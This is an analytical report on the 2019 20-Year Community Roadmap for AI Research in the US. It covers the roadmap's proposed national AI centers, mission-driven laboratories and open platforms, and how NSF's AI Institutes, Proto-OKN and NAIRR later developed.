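# The 20-Year AI Roadmap's proposals for national AI centers, open platforms and workforce training

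## What the roadmap proposed and why its authors wanted new institutions

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), or the 20-Year AI Roadmap, is a plan for publicly funded artificial intelligence (AI) research, written on behalf of two computing organizations. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) develops long-range research plans for computing and is a committee of the Computing Research Association (CRA). The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of US academic computing research, also funds the CCC. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society with more than 4,000 members. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California was its president at the time, and Bart Selman of Cornell University was its president-elect.

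Most of the roadmap is a research agenda in three areas: "integrated intelligence" (combining separate AI skills and stores of knowledge in one system), "meaningful interaction" (AI that communicates and works with people in ways they can trust), and "self-aware learning" (systems that learn from little data and can tell how uncertain their results are). In the later chapters, on money and organization, the authors asked for large multi-university research centers, long-lived laboratories in places such as hospitals and schools, a shared public stock of data and software, and AI training from kindergarten to the doctorate and beyond. They believed universities no longer had the means to do the most important AI research, and that companies had the means but would leave much of it undone.

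### Authorship and process

The AI roadmap was modeled on a 2009 roadmap for robotics research that the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) had backed, and which was followed in 2011 by a federal program, the National Robotics Initiative. *CCC @ AAAS 2020* (Douglas, 2020) describes a talk in which Dan Lopresti, a member of the AI roadmap's steering committee, recounted that the CCC decided in the summer of 2018 that AI should have a similar plan and then enlisted AAAI. The entry for the first workshop in the CCC's *2018 Visioning Activities* instead traces the roadmap to a request from NSF, which wanted help prioritizing research investments. Both accounts can be true, but NSF's request is useful context because the researchers responded to a funding agency's question about priorities by calling for much more funding.

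The roadmap's main premise also had support in the White House before the first workshop met. CRA's *A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the first announcement of the project, included remarks by Michael Kratsios, then deputy US chief technology officer. Kratsios held that companies could drive breakthroughs in applications, but that the federal government had to lead on basic research.

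The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) held three invitation-only workshops, one for each research area, in November 2018 and January 2019. About 30 researchers attended each, according to the CCC's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap Workshop 1*, and they split their time between technical questions and social needs such as health and education. In all, 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial organizations took part, including a few from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This was a broad sample of academic AI but a thin one of industry, which is a weakness in a document that discusses companies' behavior at length.

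On January 28, 2019, the chairs presented interim ideas to more than 500 people at a town hall during AAAI's annual conference in Honolulu. Drobnis (2019), in *AI Roadmap is Presented to the Community at the AAAI Conference*, quoted Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford, who said the field needed "an army of AI stars, not just a platoon". A summary followed in March. The full draft came out on May 13, with comments due by May 28 (Wright 2019, *Request Comments on Draft*). The CCC released the final version on August 6. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (CRA 2019) reports that more than 100 people had contributed by then.

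### The argument for public institutions

Chapter 4 of the roadmap contains six findings, and the first two are about how the science had changed. AI began in universities with a focus on algorithms and theories. By 2019, the roadmap argued, it had become an experimental science that depended on large datasets, powerful computers and engineers to run them. Image recognition had advanced rapidly with these resources, while other areas were "starving for appropriate data". University funding had not kept up. Since the mid-1980s, fundamental AI research had relied mostly on short grants to small, single-investigator laboratories, which limited the experiments researchers could attempt. Academics therefore tended to pick well-specified tasks in closed domains. Systems meant to handle open-ended tasks and changing conditions need testing in places such as hospitals, which small grants cannot fund.

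The roadmap's third finding concerned industry. Companies had built on academic research and then assembled their own datasets, special-purpose computers, large engineering staffs, and knowledge graphs, which are machine-readable collections of facts about people, places and things. They kept most of this private because it gave them an edge over competitors. Gil and Selman gave as examples Google's Knowledge Graph and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose underlying neural network had never been available to outside researchers. They called this secrecy understandable but objected that industry "is largely driven by practical, near-term solutions", and elsewhere they attributed most of its AI research to advertising and product recommendation. Universities asked the long-term questions but lacked the equipment to pursue them. Gil and Selman thought companies would eventually suffer too,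 because they would produce fewer innovations without answers to foundational questions.

The fourth finding is that demand for AI experts far exceeded supply, faculty were following the data and salaries into industry, and women and minorities were even scarcer in AI than in computing as a whole. The fifth is that companies had put AI on the market before working out safety engineering for it, and that it was already influencing decisions in criminal justice, credit, hiring and college admissions. The authors wanted universities to research where such systems might do more harm than good, partly because the incentives of companies and academics were diverging. Unlike the third finding, this argument would hold even if companies did every kind of basic research, because it depends on what they have reason to look for.

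The sixth finding is the request for money. The roadmap cited as precedents LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves ($1.1 billion), the Human Genome Project ($2.7 billion) and the Apollo program ($144 billion). These show that large public investments in science can succeed, but the analogies are loose. Each project had a central aim whose achievement anyone could recognize, while the roadmap has many aims spread over three research areas and two decades. A single one of its proposed centers, at about $100 million a year for at least ten years, would cost nearly as much as LIGO, with no obvious equivalent to detecting gravitational waves as its goal.

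Chapter 5 gives two examples from AI itself. Speech recognition took four decades of research, mostly in academia, before it was ready to sell in the 1990s. The basic ideas behind neural networks date from the 1980s and took decades more to succeed. Both examples are good evidence for patience but weaker evidence for big institutions, because by the roadmap's own account the neural-network researchers of those decades worked under the same system of small grants that it blames for holding the field back.

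The roadmap also cites foreign competition in its sixth finding. Germany had allocated €3 billion to AI and France €1.5 billion. Britain had pledged £1 billion, along with money for 1,000 doctorates and 8,000 specialized teachers. China had announced billions over five years, including at least four centers at $50 million a year each, a national laboratory at $1 billion a year, and the training of 500 instructors and 5,000 students. China's plan most closely matches what Gil and Selman had in mind, though each of their centers would have had twice the budget of a Chinese one. The finding omits a $2 billion AI program that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already announced, even though the Computing Community Consortium pointed to it when advertising its first workshop.

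### How the parts fit together

The authors gave the name National AI Infrastructure to four linked proposals:

- **Open AI platforms and resources** (no relation to the company OpenAI): a shared stock of data, software, knowledge, testbeds and computing, all of it "AI-ready", meaning that AI researchers can use it with reasonable effort.
- **Community-driven AI challenges:** long-running competitions whose rules the researchers themselves revise as the field advances. The model was RoboCup, a robot soccer federation whose participants elect the committees that set the rules.
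- **National AI Research Centers:** multi-university centers, each devoted to one long-term theme.
- **Mission-Driven AI Laboratories:** laboratories in real settings, where researchers develop and test AI for a public purpose.

Each was supposed to support the others. If a research center developed a method for warning nurses that a patient is about to deteriorate, a laboratory in a working hospital would test it on the wards, where clinicians could explain why it fails. Data from consenting patients could go into the shared platform, under privacy rules, and become the basis for a challenge open to researchers everywhere. The hospital would then test the next round of methods. Without the hospital, the center would have only old records to work with, and each new team would have to collect its own data if there were no shared platform.

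The second main recommendation was workforce training, which would use the same facilities so that students learned on equipment comparable to industry's. The third was to expand the "core programs", the existing federal grants that go mostly to individual investigators or small teams, and not to take money from them to pay for the new institutions.

This structure took shape over about seven months. The town hall slides, *Developing a 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019), propose an open national platform, larger and longer funding programs, broader education, and work on policy and ethics, but no new centers or laboratories. Those first appear in the March summary, where Gil and Selman describe "National AI Laboratories" as government organizations that would support the platform and the challenges and serve fields such as health and education. By May these were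 called Mission-Driven AI Laboratories and were no longer described as government organizations. The models cited for them, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, were mostly institutions that universities run with federal money, and the ownership of the new laboratories remained unsettled.

The recommendation on core programs was also added between March and May, probably because researchers who relied on small grants did not want to lose funding to the centers. The new text says that the initiatives must not come at the expense of existing programs. In March the authors had also complained that excitement over data-rich machine learning was drawing faculty, students and courses away from other areas of AI. The May draft no longer listed this among the field's obstacles. In hindsight the cut was fortunate, because the most powerful systems of the following years came from data-rich machine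 learning.

The last change was to the tone of the sixth finding. In the May draft, Gil and Selman warned that US leadership in AI was "at risk" without strategic investments, and they began with foreign programs, including €20 billion from the European Union. In August they instead promised scientific and economic progress in the heading, put the American precedents first, and dropped the EU figure.

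### The claim that industry works only on near-term problems

Much of this argument depends on the third finding, which was already doubtful in 2019. The roadmap's own example of what companies withhold is AlphaGo, a program that plays Go and has no direct connection to advertising. Its infrastructure diagram even compares the proposed publicly funded laboratories to DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo.

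By late 2026 the claim was no longer tenable as written. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundational assumption of computer science that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with *n* on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to find a setting that satisfies every rule or show that none exists. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, which is about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for a few hundred. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time grows more slowly. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science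 and physics*, reported the result along with others in mathematics and physics.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated when the new method starts to behave differently from trying every setting. The version that achieves the paper's main bound does so only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation removes the basis for every hardness result that assumed the hypothesis, but it makes no practical calculation faster.

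Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis is a stranger case because it reverses the roles that the roadmap assigned. The hypothesis, which is tied to the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for nearly 170 years, and according to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians avoided it as a waste of their time. An Anthropic staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased research version of the company's model, Claude, to "take a real stab" at it. The first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found a new lower bound related to the problem, but not a proof. A proof, made with AI, followed in November 2026. Anthropic has also reported that Claude can find mathematical flaws in encryption algorithms themselves, whereas earlier it had found programmers' mistakes in using them.

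The 20-Year AI Roadmap also misjudged the pace of progress. It expected AI to be "far from having general intelligent capabilities" even after 20 years. In a 2020 talk that Douglas summarized, Gil suggested that by 2040 AI systems might be co-authors of scientific papers, pursuing hypotheses independently. Claude's work on the zeta function fits that description about 14 years early. Decade-long funding and 20-year goals made sense when the field advanced at the pace of speech recognition, but they are harder to defend if a research theme can be overtaken before its center is fully staffed.

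The roadmap still has a good defense, because companies solved these problems with AI, while the roadmap mostly concerned questions about AI and how people use it. Proving a famous theorem suits a company because a computer can check the proof, the work may take only days, and the result advertises the model. A study of whether an AI tutor helps children over several years has none of these advantages, and it might show that a product does not work. In March 2019 Gil and Selman listed scientific discovery, education and public policy as sectors that industry favored less. Scientific discovery no longer belongs on that list, but the case for the other two, and for independent research on harm, is much stronger.

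Anthropic published its bound and a technical explanation, but the model that found the bound was unreleased. The complaint about AlphaGo applies here too, because outsiders can check the result but cannot examine the system that produced it. Outsiders also cannot judge how much other fundamental work companies do and never publish, so this part of the reply is based on a few visible cases.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also left universities with a job that the roadmap's authors had not foreseen. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand, check and release the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. OpenAI did not pay them. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reported that Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, and that the team wrote a clearer one before anything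 went public.

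## National AI Research Centers and Mission-Driven AI Laboratories

The 20-Year AI Roadmap proposed about $100 million a year in research funding for each research center and each mission-driven laboratory, but the centers and laboratories would need very different staffs.

### The design of a center

Gil and Selman suggested six example themes for the centers: open knowledge networks, cognitive architectures (software designs for a complete mind), fair and trustworthy AI, representation learning (how a system learns useful ways to encode its data), assistive robotics, and personal assistants that serve one person for life. A small core of universities would run each center, with a large network of affiliates that would include liberal arts colleges, community colleges and schools. The centers would also develop material for the shared platforms and oversee the community challenges in their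 fields.

The table shows the staffing that Gil and Selman proposed for each institution. The last two rows are calculated from their figures.

| | Research center | Mission-driven laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 100 full-time faculty, some from other disciplines | 50 permanent researchers |
| Visitors | 50 fellows from universities and industry | 50 people from the centers |
| AI engineers | 200 | 100–200 |
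| Students | 500 | no figure |
| Domain experts and staff | no figure | 100 |
| Total people | 850 | 300–400 |
| Research money per person per year | about $118,000 | about $250,000–$333,000 |

A center costs less per person mainly because most of its people are students. Its $118,000 also has to cover computing.

Engineers would outnumber faculty two to one at the proposed centers because large experiments need people to build and maintain their datasets and software, which a grant that supports two or three professors cannot pay for. Industry already employed engineers in large numbers alongside its researchers. Gil and Selman put DeepMind at about 400 AI scientists and 600 software developers.

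The 20-Year AI Roadmap identified only three academic or nonprofit AI centers with long-term funding, all much smaller than the proposed national centers. The University of Maryland's language center had about 60 researchers and 70 visitors. The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California and the privately funded Allen Institute for AI each had about 100 people. None of the three spanned several institutions, so AI had no precedent for a team of 850 people working on one theme across many campuses.

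### The design of a laboratory

Each laboratory's $100 million a year would pay only for AI research, with a separate budget for operations. The Roadmap calls for directors with strong AI credentials to maintain the quality of the research. It is inconsistent about how long the funding would last. The summary gives the laboratories "decade-long funding", the detailed proposal gives them "several decades", and a diagram shows "multi-decade funding" for both laboratories and centers. The difference between one decade and three is $2 billion per laboratory.

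The roadmap's summary and recommendations do not specify how many centers or laboratories to build or what they would cost together, so Congress would have had to decide how much to build before writing a budget. One center for each of the six themes and one laboratory for each of the five settings described (hospitals, homes, schools, science laboratories and disaster response) would cost $1.1 billion a year, excluding the laboratories' operating costs. NSF was then spending a little over $500 million a year on AI research, according to the press release in CRA's *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes* (2020).

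Visitors would carry requirements and results between the centers and the laboratories. Each laboratory would host 50 people from the centers at any time, as many as it had permanent researchers. If there were equal numbers of centers and laboratories, each center would have an average of 50 people away. If they were all professors, that would be half the center's faculty.

No such laboratory existed in AI, so Gil and Selman looked to other sciences for models:

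- **SLAC**, a particle physics laboratory founded at Stanford in 1962, had produced four Nobel-winning results. It had more than 1,500 staff and visitors and a budget of over $430 million.
- **The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR)** had more than 700 people and over $165 million a year. A nonprofit consortium of more than 100 universities runs it with NSF money.
- **The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL)**, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, had more than 6,000 employees and nearly $1.5 billion a year. Its AI researchers had put their own software on space missions.

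SLAC, JPL and NCAR all combine federal money and a permanent staff with close ties to universities, and they have lasted for decades. Their budgets also suggest that the proposed laboratory budget was realistic. They come to about $287,000 per person at SLAC, $250,000 at JPL and $236,000 at NCAR, although those sums include operations. The comparison is weaker in terms of purpose, because SLAC exists for research and can schedule its accelerator around experiments, whereas a hospital's first duty is to its patients.

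### The AI-ready hospital

The Roadmap's most detailed example is the hospital. Old records can show whether a warning about a patient would have been right, but not whether a nurse would have acted on it. To test a method on current patients, a researcher has to find clinicians with time to spare and get permission to use the data. Gil and Selman wrote that full trials were rare and typically came only after many years.

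In an AI-ready hospital, AI researchers would help design the computer systems so that an experimental program could read patient records and add to them. Clinicians, trial specialists and engineers would work with researchers as part of their jobs, helping to choose problems, design experiments and extract data. Researchers would have access only to patients who had agreed to a given study, and their computers would have to comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Medical and nursing students would train there. The 20-Year AI Roadmap proposes such hospitals in varied locations, because a system that works for one group of patients may fail for another.

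The 20-Year AI Roadmap raises two of the main objections to using a hospital as a mission-driven AI laboratory, but does not answer them. It asks whether a patient could opt out, and whether such a hospital could be the only one in a rural area or a city neighborhood. The questions are connected, because a right to refuse is of little use to someone with no other hospital nearby. Consent to each study works for a program that advises on a patient's own treatment, which she can decline, but the Roadmap's list of uses also includes bed management and staffing, and software that assigns beds affects everyone on the ward. The government could build these hospitals only where patients have a second one to go to, but that would leave out many of the rural patients whose data would make the systems more reliable.

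AI-ready schools have the same problem, and the 20-Year AI Roadmap gives it less attention there. It proposes that schools have agreements for students to take part in experiments, and privacy protections for the data. It does not discuss what would happen to a child whose parents objected and who had no other school to attend.

### The National AI Research Institutes

On October 8, 2019, two months after the roadmap came out, NSF and four other federal agencies invited proposals for National AI Research Institutes. The call, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), offered each institute $16 million to $20 million over four or five years, up to $4 million a year. Every institute had to link several organizations under one leader and combine foundational research with "use-inspired" research, meaning basic research on a problem from a field such as farming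 or education. NSF announced seven institutes in 2020, 11 in 2021 and seven in 2023. By July 2025 there were 29, according to AIVO, the network's coordinating hub.

The institutes are organized much like the proposed centers. Each has a theme and a group of universities, and some include community colleges. Wenatchee Valley College, for example, is a partner in an agricultural institute led by Washington State University. But the institutes are much smaller. Each receives $4 million a year, 4% of a center's budget. At a center's cost per person, that would pay for 34 people, often spread over half a dozen campuses. Running all 29 institutes at once would cost about $116 million a year, little more than one center.

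Actual federal spending on the institutes has been uneven. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) lists an estimated $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, with $72.3 million projected for 2025. Some of this variation comes from the timing of payments. The Department of Agriculture gave several of its institutes $8 million each in 2023 and planned little or nothing for them in 2024. Companies including Intel, Accenture, Amazon and Google also help fund some institutes.

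The CCC responded on the day NSF published the call. Wright (2019), in *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!*, called the institutes "considerably less ambitious" than the roadmap's centers. Wright found this "not surprising in the current budget environment" but thought the institutes could be "a down-payment" on the research capacity the country would need.

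### How much the roadmap influenced the institutes

The evidence that the roadmap influenced NSF's program is circumstantial. NSF had asked for the roadmap, and its call for proposals, which had a similar design, appeared soon after the roadmap did. However, NSF cited the government's own 2019 AI research plan when it explained the program, and did not name the roadmap. It said that "visioning activities in the scientific community" had informed the plan, and these probably included the roadmap, since the CCC calls its own projects "visioning." CRA linked the two more openly by placing a reminder of the roadmap's recommendation above NSF's announcement of the first seven institutes, but CRA is the CCC's parent organization and had an interest in the roadmap getting credit.

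Other factors also contributed to the October call. On February 11, 2019, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to make AI a priority in their research budgets. That was a month before Gil and Selman's published summary first mentioned new laboratories. Five agencies had to agree on the call, so they had probably started on it well before August.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is even weaker evidence of the roadmap's influence. Congress told NSF to lead other agencies in funding the institutes. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the act requires the institutes to have public and private partners, conduct research across several universities, address ethics and safety, and train a broad workforce. All of this is in the roadmap, but it also describes NSF's existing program, which had announced its first seven institutes months before the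 act passed. In a later call, NSF cited another supporter, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The roadmap most likely added researchers' support for something the government already had reasons to do. It had little visible effect on the amount of funding.

### When the first awards ended

The act also requires an annual report on the institutes. The National Science and Technology Council's report describes each institute's aims and partners but does not evaluate its results. NSF and the institutes have published their own figures. According to NSF, more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators have benefited from classroom tools and courses developed by an institute in Colorado, and programs such as Stable Diffusion 3 now use image-generation work from an institute in Texas. These are real achievements, but they cannot show whether the same money would have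 produced more as small grants.

NSF's renewal decisions come closest to an evaluation of the institutes. NSF funded five of the first seven institutes and renewed four of those five. In July 2025 it renewed the Colorado and Texas institutes and one in Illinois that uses AI to discover molecules. In June 2026 it raised annual funding for the fourth, an institute for AI and physics at MIT, from $4 million to $4.98 million, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*.

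The fifth, AI2ES, studied trustworthy AI for weather forecasting under the University of Oklahoma. NSF did not renew it and gave no specific reason. Its director, Amy McGovern, said in FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that the decision "destroys AI2ES". The institute had supported about 50 students at one partner university, Texas A&M–Corpus Christi, including ten from a community college, which is the kind of reach the roadmap wanted from its affiliates.

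A successful institute whose grant is renewed receives ten years of funding in total, as the roadmap wanted, but without a ten-year commitment at the start. *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), published by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that the original calls did not promise renewal and that outside reviewers judge each application. This makes it harder for institutes to offer long-term jobs. But a five-year review also lets an institute change direction in a fast-moving field, an advantage the roadmap underrated. The Texas institute plans to extend generative AI to protein engineering and medical imaging, and the MIT institute now wants to use physics to explain how AI systems work.

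New teams have no way in at present. Granted reported in September 2026 that NSF had no competition open for new institutes.

### Is there anything like the laboratories?

Some institutes have taken on missions that the Roadmap proposed for the laboratories. The Colorado institute develops its tools with teachers in ordinary classrooms, and an institute led by Georgia Tech works on AI to help older people stay independent, which was also a purpose of the proposed AI-ready home. Neither institute has a permanent site that other researchers can use.

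The closest large program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It uses the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which Gil and Selman cited as models, to speed up scientific research with AI, drawing on the laboratories' supercomputers and data. This resembles the roadmap's "AI-ready science laboratory", where AI systems would connect directly to the instruments and help run experiments. In one project, a Georgia Tech researcher would work with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on AI for running and maintaining fusion plants, though the award was still under negotiation when the university announced it.

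The Genesis Mission adds AI to laboratories that already existed, and it serves science, energy and national security, not patients or pupils.

NSF is trying a different approach with X-Labs, a program for research teams that have no institutional home. According to Granted, in October 2026 NSF named six founding partners, including the Sloan Foundation and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, with more than $300 million in commitments. The partners are offering cleanrooms, floor space and a robotic laboratory. Like the roadmap, X-Labs is based on the view that small university grants do not suit every kind of research, but it works outside universities, whereas the roadmap wanted to strengthen them.

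### Core funding in 2026

Under the roadmap, new institutions must not take money from the core programs. This condition mattered because agencies were already turning down competitive AI proposals for lack of funds, as Gil and Selman noted.

The institutes alone do not seem to have broken that condition. NSF now spends about $700 million a year on AI, according to the Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). That is nearly $200 million more than in 2020, an increase larger than the full cost of the institutes. But inflation accounts for over half of the increase, and the total also includes the pilot of a shared computing program, so funding for small grants may have grown little in real terms.

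The greater danger is to NSF as a whole. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $3.9 billion, a cut of 56.9 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress provided $8.75 billion instead. The administration requested $3.9 billion again for fiscal 2027, according to AAU. On April 30, 2026, a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, a 20 percent cut, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). NSF's research account would be cut by about 10 percent, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges. Scientific American reported that the Senate had not yet scheduled a hearing on its own bill at that point.

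Even the money that Congress has approved is reaching researchers slowly. In April, APS News (2026) reported that every NSF directorate was behind earlier years in making awards, with new grants and competitive renewals especially low. The agency was behind even 2025, when thousands of grants were canceled. In these conditions, the roadmap's promise to add large institutions without cutting small grants is very hard to keep, since one full-size center would take a seventh of NSF's AI spending.

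### Large centers or many small grants

The first argument for small grants is that no one knows in advance which ideas will work. If a small grant costs $200,000 a year, one center's budget would pay for 500 of them, and each could support a different idea. A committee choosing a handful of national themes might well have passed over neural networks during the decades when they were unpopular. Small grants also need less management than NSF's institutes, each of which must have a managing director or project manager, a management team and an outside advisory board. Ending a small grant also does limited damage, whereas NSF's single decision on AI2ES broke up a team from seven universities.

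McGovern replied in FedScoop that a large grant gets people to work together who otherwise would not, and that awards to one or two researchers cannot. AI2ES combined AI, weather science and research on how forecasters come to trust a prediction. Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, doubted that the national weather agency could easily set up a replacement and expected it to rely more on private companies.

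This reply is stronger for the laboratories than for the centers. Five hundred small grants would not produce a hospital ready for experiments, because no single grant holder can redesign the records system or give nurses time for research. A center for representation learning consists mostly of people and computers, and its members could do much of the same work on separate grants if they had good shared data and computing, which the roadmap also proposed to provide. If there is money for only one, the laboratories are the better use of it.

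## Open platforms for data, knowledge, testbeds and computing

The 20-Year AI Roadmap proposes that everything in its open AI platforms be AI-ready, open and composable. An AI-ready dataset, for example, might already be cleaned and connected to computers that can process it. "Open" means that anyone can inspect, reuse and extend the resources under a standard license, though some licenses might restrict commercial use. "Composable" means that the parts work together because they follow common standards.

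The platforms were meant mainly to save effort, since separate projects often build the same software and struggle to compare results. Gil and Selman also expected small technology companies, firms in other industries, government offices and scientists outside AI to gain tools that only the largest companies could afford to build. The platforms would also give students practical training and might help keep professors in universities.

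### Data, software and testbeds

Gil and Selman's best example of shared data driving progress is ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. In 2012, a University of Toronto team trained a neural network on about 1.2 million of these images and entered the annual ImageNet contest. Its error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up. The result was hard to dismiss because every contestant faced the same test, and deep learning spread quickly through the field afterward. The computing was cheap, since the team used two graphics cards made for video games.

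ImageNet tests classification, a task Gil and Selman thought was already too common in shared datasets. Researchers could find plenty of pet pictures to sort into categories, but few collections of emails and to-do lists, or of sensor readings from self-driving cars. Governments and scientists had much other useful data, but AI researchers often did not know it existed or could not use its format. The new repositories would provide documentation, quality control and a clear statement of the problem each dataset could help solve.

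Open software was in better shape, partly because Google had released TensorFlow and Facebook had released PyTorch, both for building neural networks. (Gil and Selman credited OpenCV, a computer vision library, to universities, but Intel started it.) The field lacked "integration frameworks", which would let a speech recognizer, a planning program and a robot's controls work as one system. Developers could either agree on standards for connecting separate components or design all the components together from the start. The first approach has since caught on, although the best-known standard, the Model Context Protocol, came from a company. Anthropic released it in 2024 to give AI assistants a common way to use outside tools and databases.

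A testbed is a real or simulated environment for trying out AI systems. Gil and Selman wanted testbeds that current methods could partly handle but not master, because progress on very simple tasks often doesn't carry over to the real world. They proposed recordings of conversations in places such as doctors' offices, made with consent, and an open platform for lifelong personal assistants. Researchers could also operate robots remotely in specially equipped homes and farms, and train them in simulations, because a robot may need years of practice.

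Few academics build testbeds because leading conferences and journals favor papers that improve scores on existing tasks over papers that introduce new tasks. Gil and Selman wanted new incentives, but funding agencies have limited power to change what gets published because the reviewers who decide are researchers themselves.

### Community challenges

Teams in the community challenges would compete using the platforms' shared data and testbeds, then add to the platforms by publishing their software. Gil and Selman thought this would produce more general ideas than large prize contests such as the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where teams tend to build for a single event.

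Their model, RoboCup, began in 1993 with the goal of building humanoid robots that can beat the World Cup champions by the middle of this century. No one could attempt that directly, so elected committees update the rules each year to push research a little further. Teams explain their methods at an annual symposium and often build simulators together. Companies have made affordable robots for the contests. Other leagues cover rescue, household and industrial robots.

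Participants also benefit from rules that suit the research they are already funded to do. Gil and Selman accepted this in RoboCup, and wanted AI researchers "rather than outsiders" to define the new challenges. Letting researchers do this is reasonable for soccer, but Gil and Selman also wanted challenges in areas such as health, where patients and nurses may know better than AI researchers what counts as success.

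DARPA has continued to use prizes. In its AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, teams competed for millions of dollars by building systems to find and fix software flaws. DARPA set the rules, but the finalists agreed to release their software publicly, much as RoboCup teams do.

### The Open Knowledge Network

Knowledge graphs store their facts as links between things. The table gives an invented example about PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

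| Thing | Link | Thing | Source | When true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA | is a type of | PFAS | chemical database | always |
| Well 12 | contains | PFOA | state laboratory | March 2024 |
| Well 12 | supplies | Green Farm | county water records | since 2019 |

If someone asks which farms use water containing PFAS, a program can follow the links from PFAS to PFOA, then to Well 12 and Green Farm, even though no single row contains the answer.

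Gil and Selman wanted a public network of such graphs, with four features they took from a 2017 federal workshop. It should be open and distributed, so that many organizations could maintain parts of it and anyone could contribute. Its format should be extensible, because simple links cannot express a statement such as "Well 12 is at risk if the landfill leaks". Each fact should come with its source (provenance) and its context, meaning when and where it is true. They gave the example that seagulls are common on coasts but not inland.

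According to the roadmap, Google already had a knowledge graph covering 1 billion entities with 70 billion assertions about them, and Microsoft had one covering 2 billion entities with 55 billion assertions. The companies kept these graphs private. They had built them for purposes such as search and advertising, so the graphs did not necessarily include specialized scientific knowledge, and they lacked broad common sense.

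NSF (2022) planned a prototype, Proto-OKN, with help from about 150 experts. *NSF and 5 other U.S. Agencies Launch Program* (Hunter, 2023) announced it as a $20 million initiative, and NSF later invested $26.7 million in 18 projects. Fifteen build graphs on subjects such as homelessness, software supply chains, wildlife and soil carbon, though none covers everyday common sense. Two develop the technology to connect the graphs, and one produces teaching materials.

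Anyone can now search the network, but its parts are poorly connected. Rose, Good and colleagues (2026), in *mcp-proto-okn*, count more than 30 graphs that "share few entities" and have no common scheme for organizing their facts. If one graph identifies Well 12 by a state number and another by its coordinates, a program cannot link the two records without extra help. The network is also less distributed than Gil and Selman intended. According to the OKN Registry's *Query Knowledge Graphs in the Open Knowledge Network*, the main search across all the graphs uses one large database that contains them all. This is sensible, since combining separate sources in the user's browser can be much slower.

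### Curated knowledge after language models

Gil and Selman expected the network to help personal assistants understand the world and to help programs connect words with their meanings. Language models have since learned to do both from ordinary text, without anyone entering facts one at a time.

Curated knowledge is still valuable when an answer has to be complete or traceable to a source. Rose and colleagues built software that lets assistants such as ChatGPT search the Proto-OKN graphs through the Model Context Protocol. In one example, they searched a catalog of biomedical datasets for cardiovascular disease. The general tag "cardiovascular disorder" returned only 447 datasets, because most of the relevant ones have narrower tags such as "atrial fibrillation". The software then looked up all 1,592 narrower terms in a curated hierarchy of diseases and searched again, finding more than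 10,000 datasets on 284 conditions, including rare inherited syndromes.

A language model could name many heart conditions from memory, but it would probably miss some of the 1,592, and the user would have no easy way to tell. The example somewhat favors the method, because Rose and colleagues compare it with a very crude search and give no error rates. But it also shows how language models have made knowledge graphs more useful. Gil and Selman listed natural ways of asking questions as a problem for future research. Searching a knowledge graph used to require a specialized query language, but an assistant can now write the query for the user.

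Machine-readable facts have also spread outside government programs. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* reports that most websites surveyed use JSON-LD, a format for including such facts in web pages. Site owners add this data mainly for search engines, so it is more useful for finding products and opening hours than for scientific topics such as soil carbon.

### The National AI Research Resource

The roadmap lists computing among the platforms' basic components, alongside data and software, but does not give it a section of its own. Computing has since become the focus of the main public program, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In 2012, the Toronto team needed only shared data and two graphics cards to produce the best image classifier in the world, but the largest models now need many thousands of far more powerful chips.

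NAIRR began with a task force that Congress ordered in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. In *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that was $750 million every two years to keep the resources up to date, according to FedScoop, with another $55 million to $65 million a year for operations. Outside providers would own most of the resources, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023). Federal News Network reported that NAIRR could be running within 21 months if Congress provided enough money.

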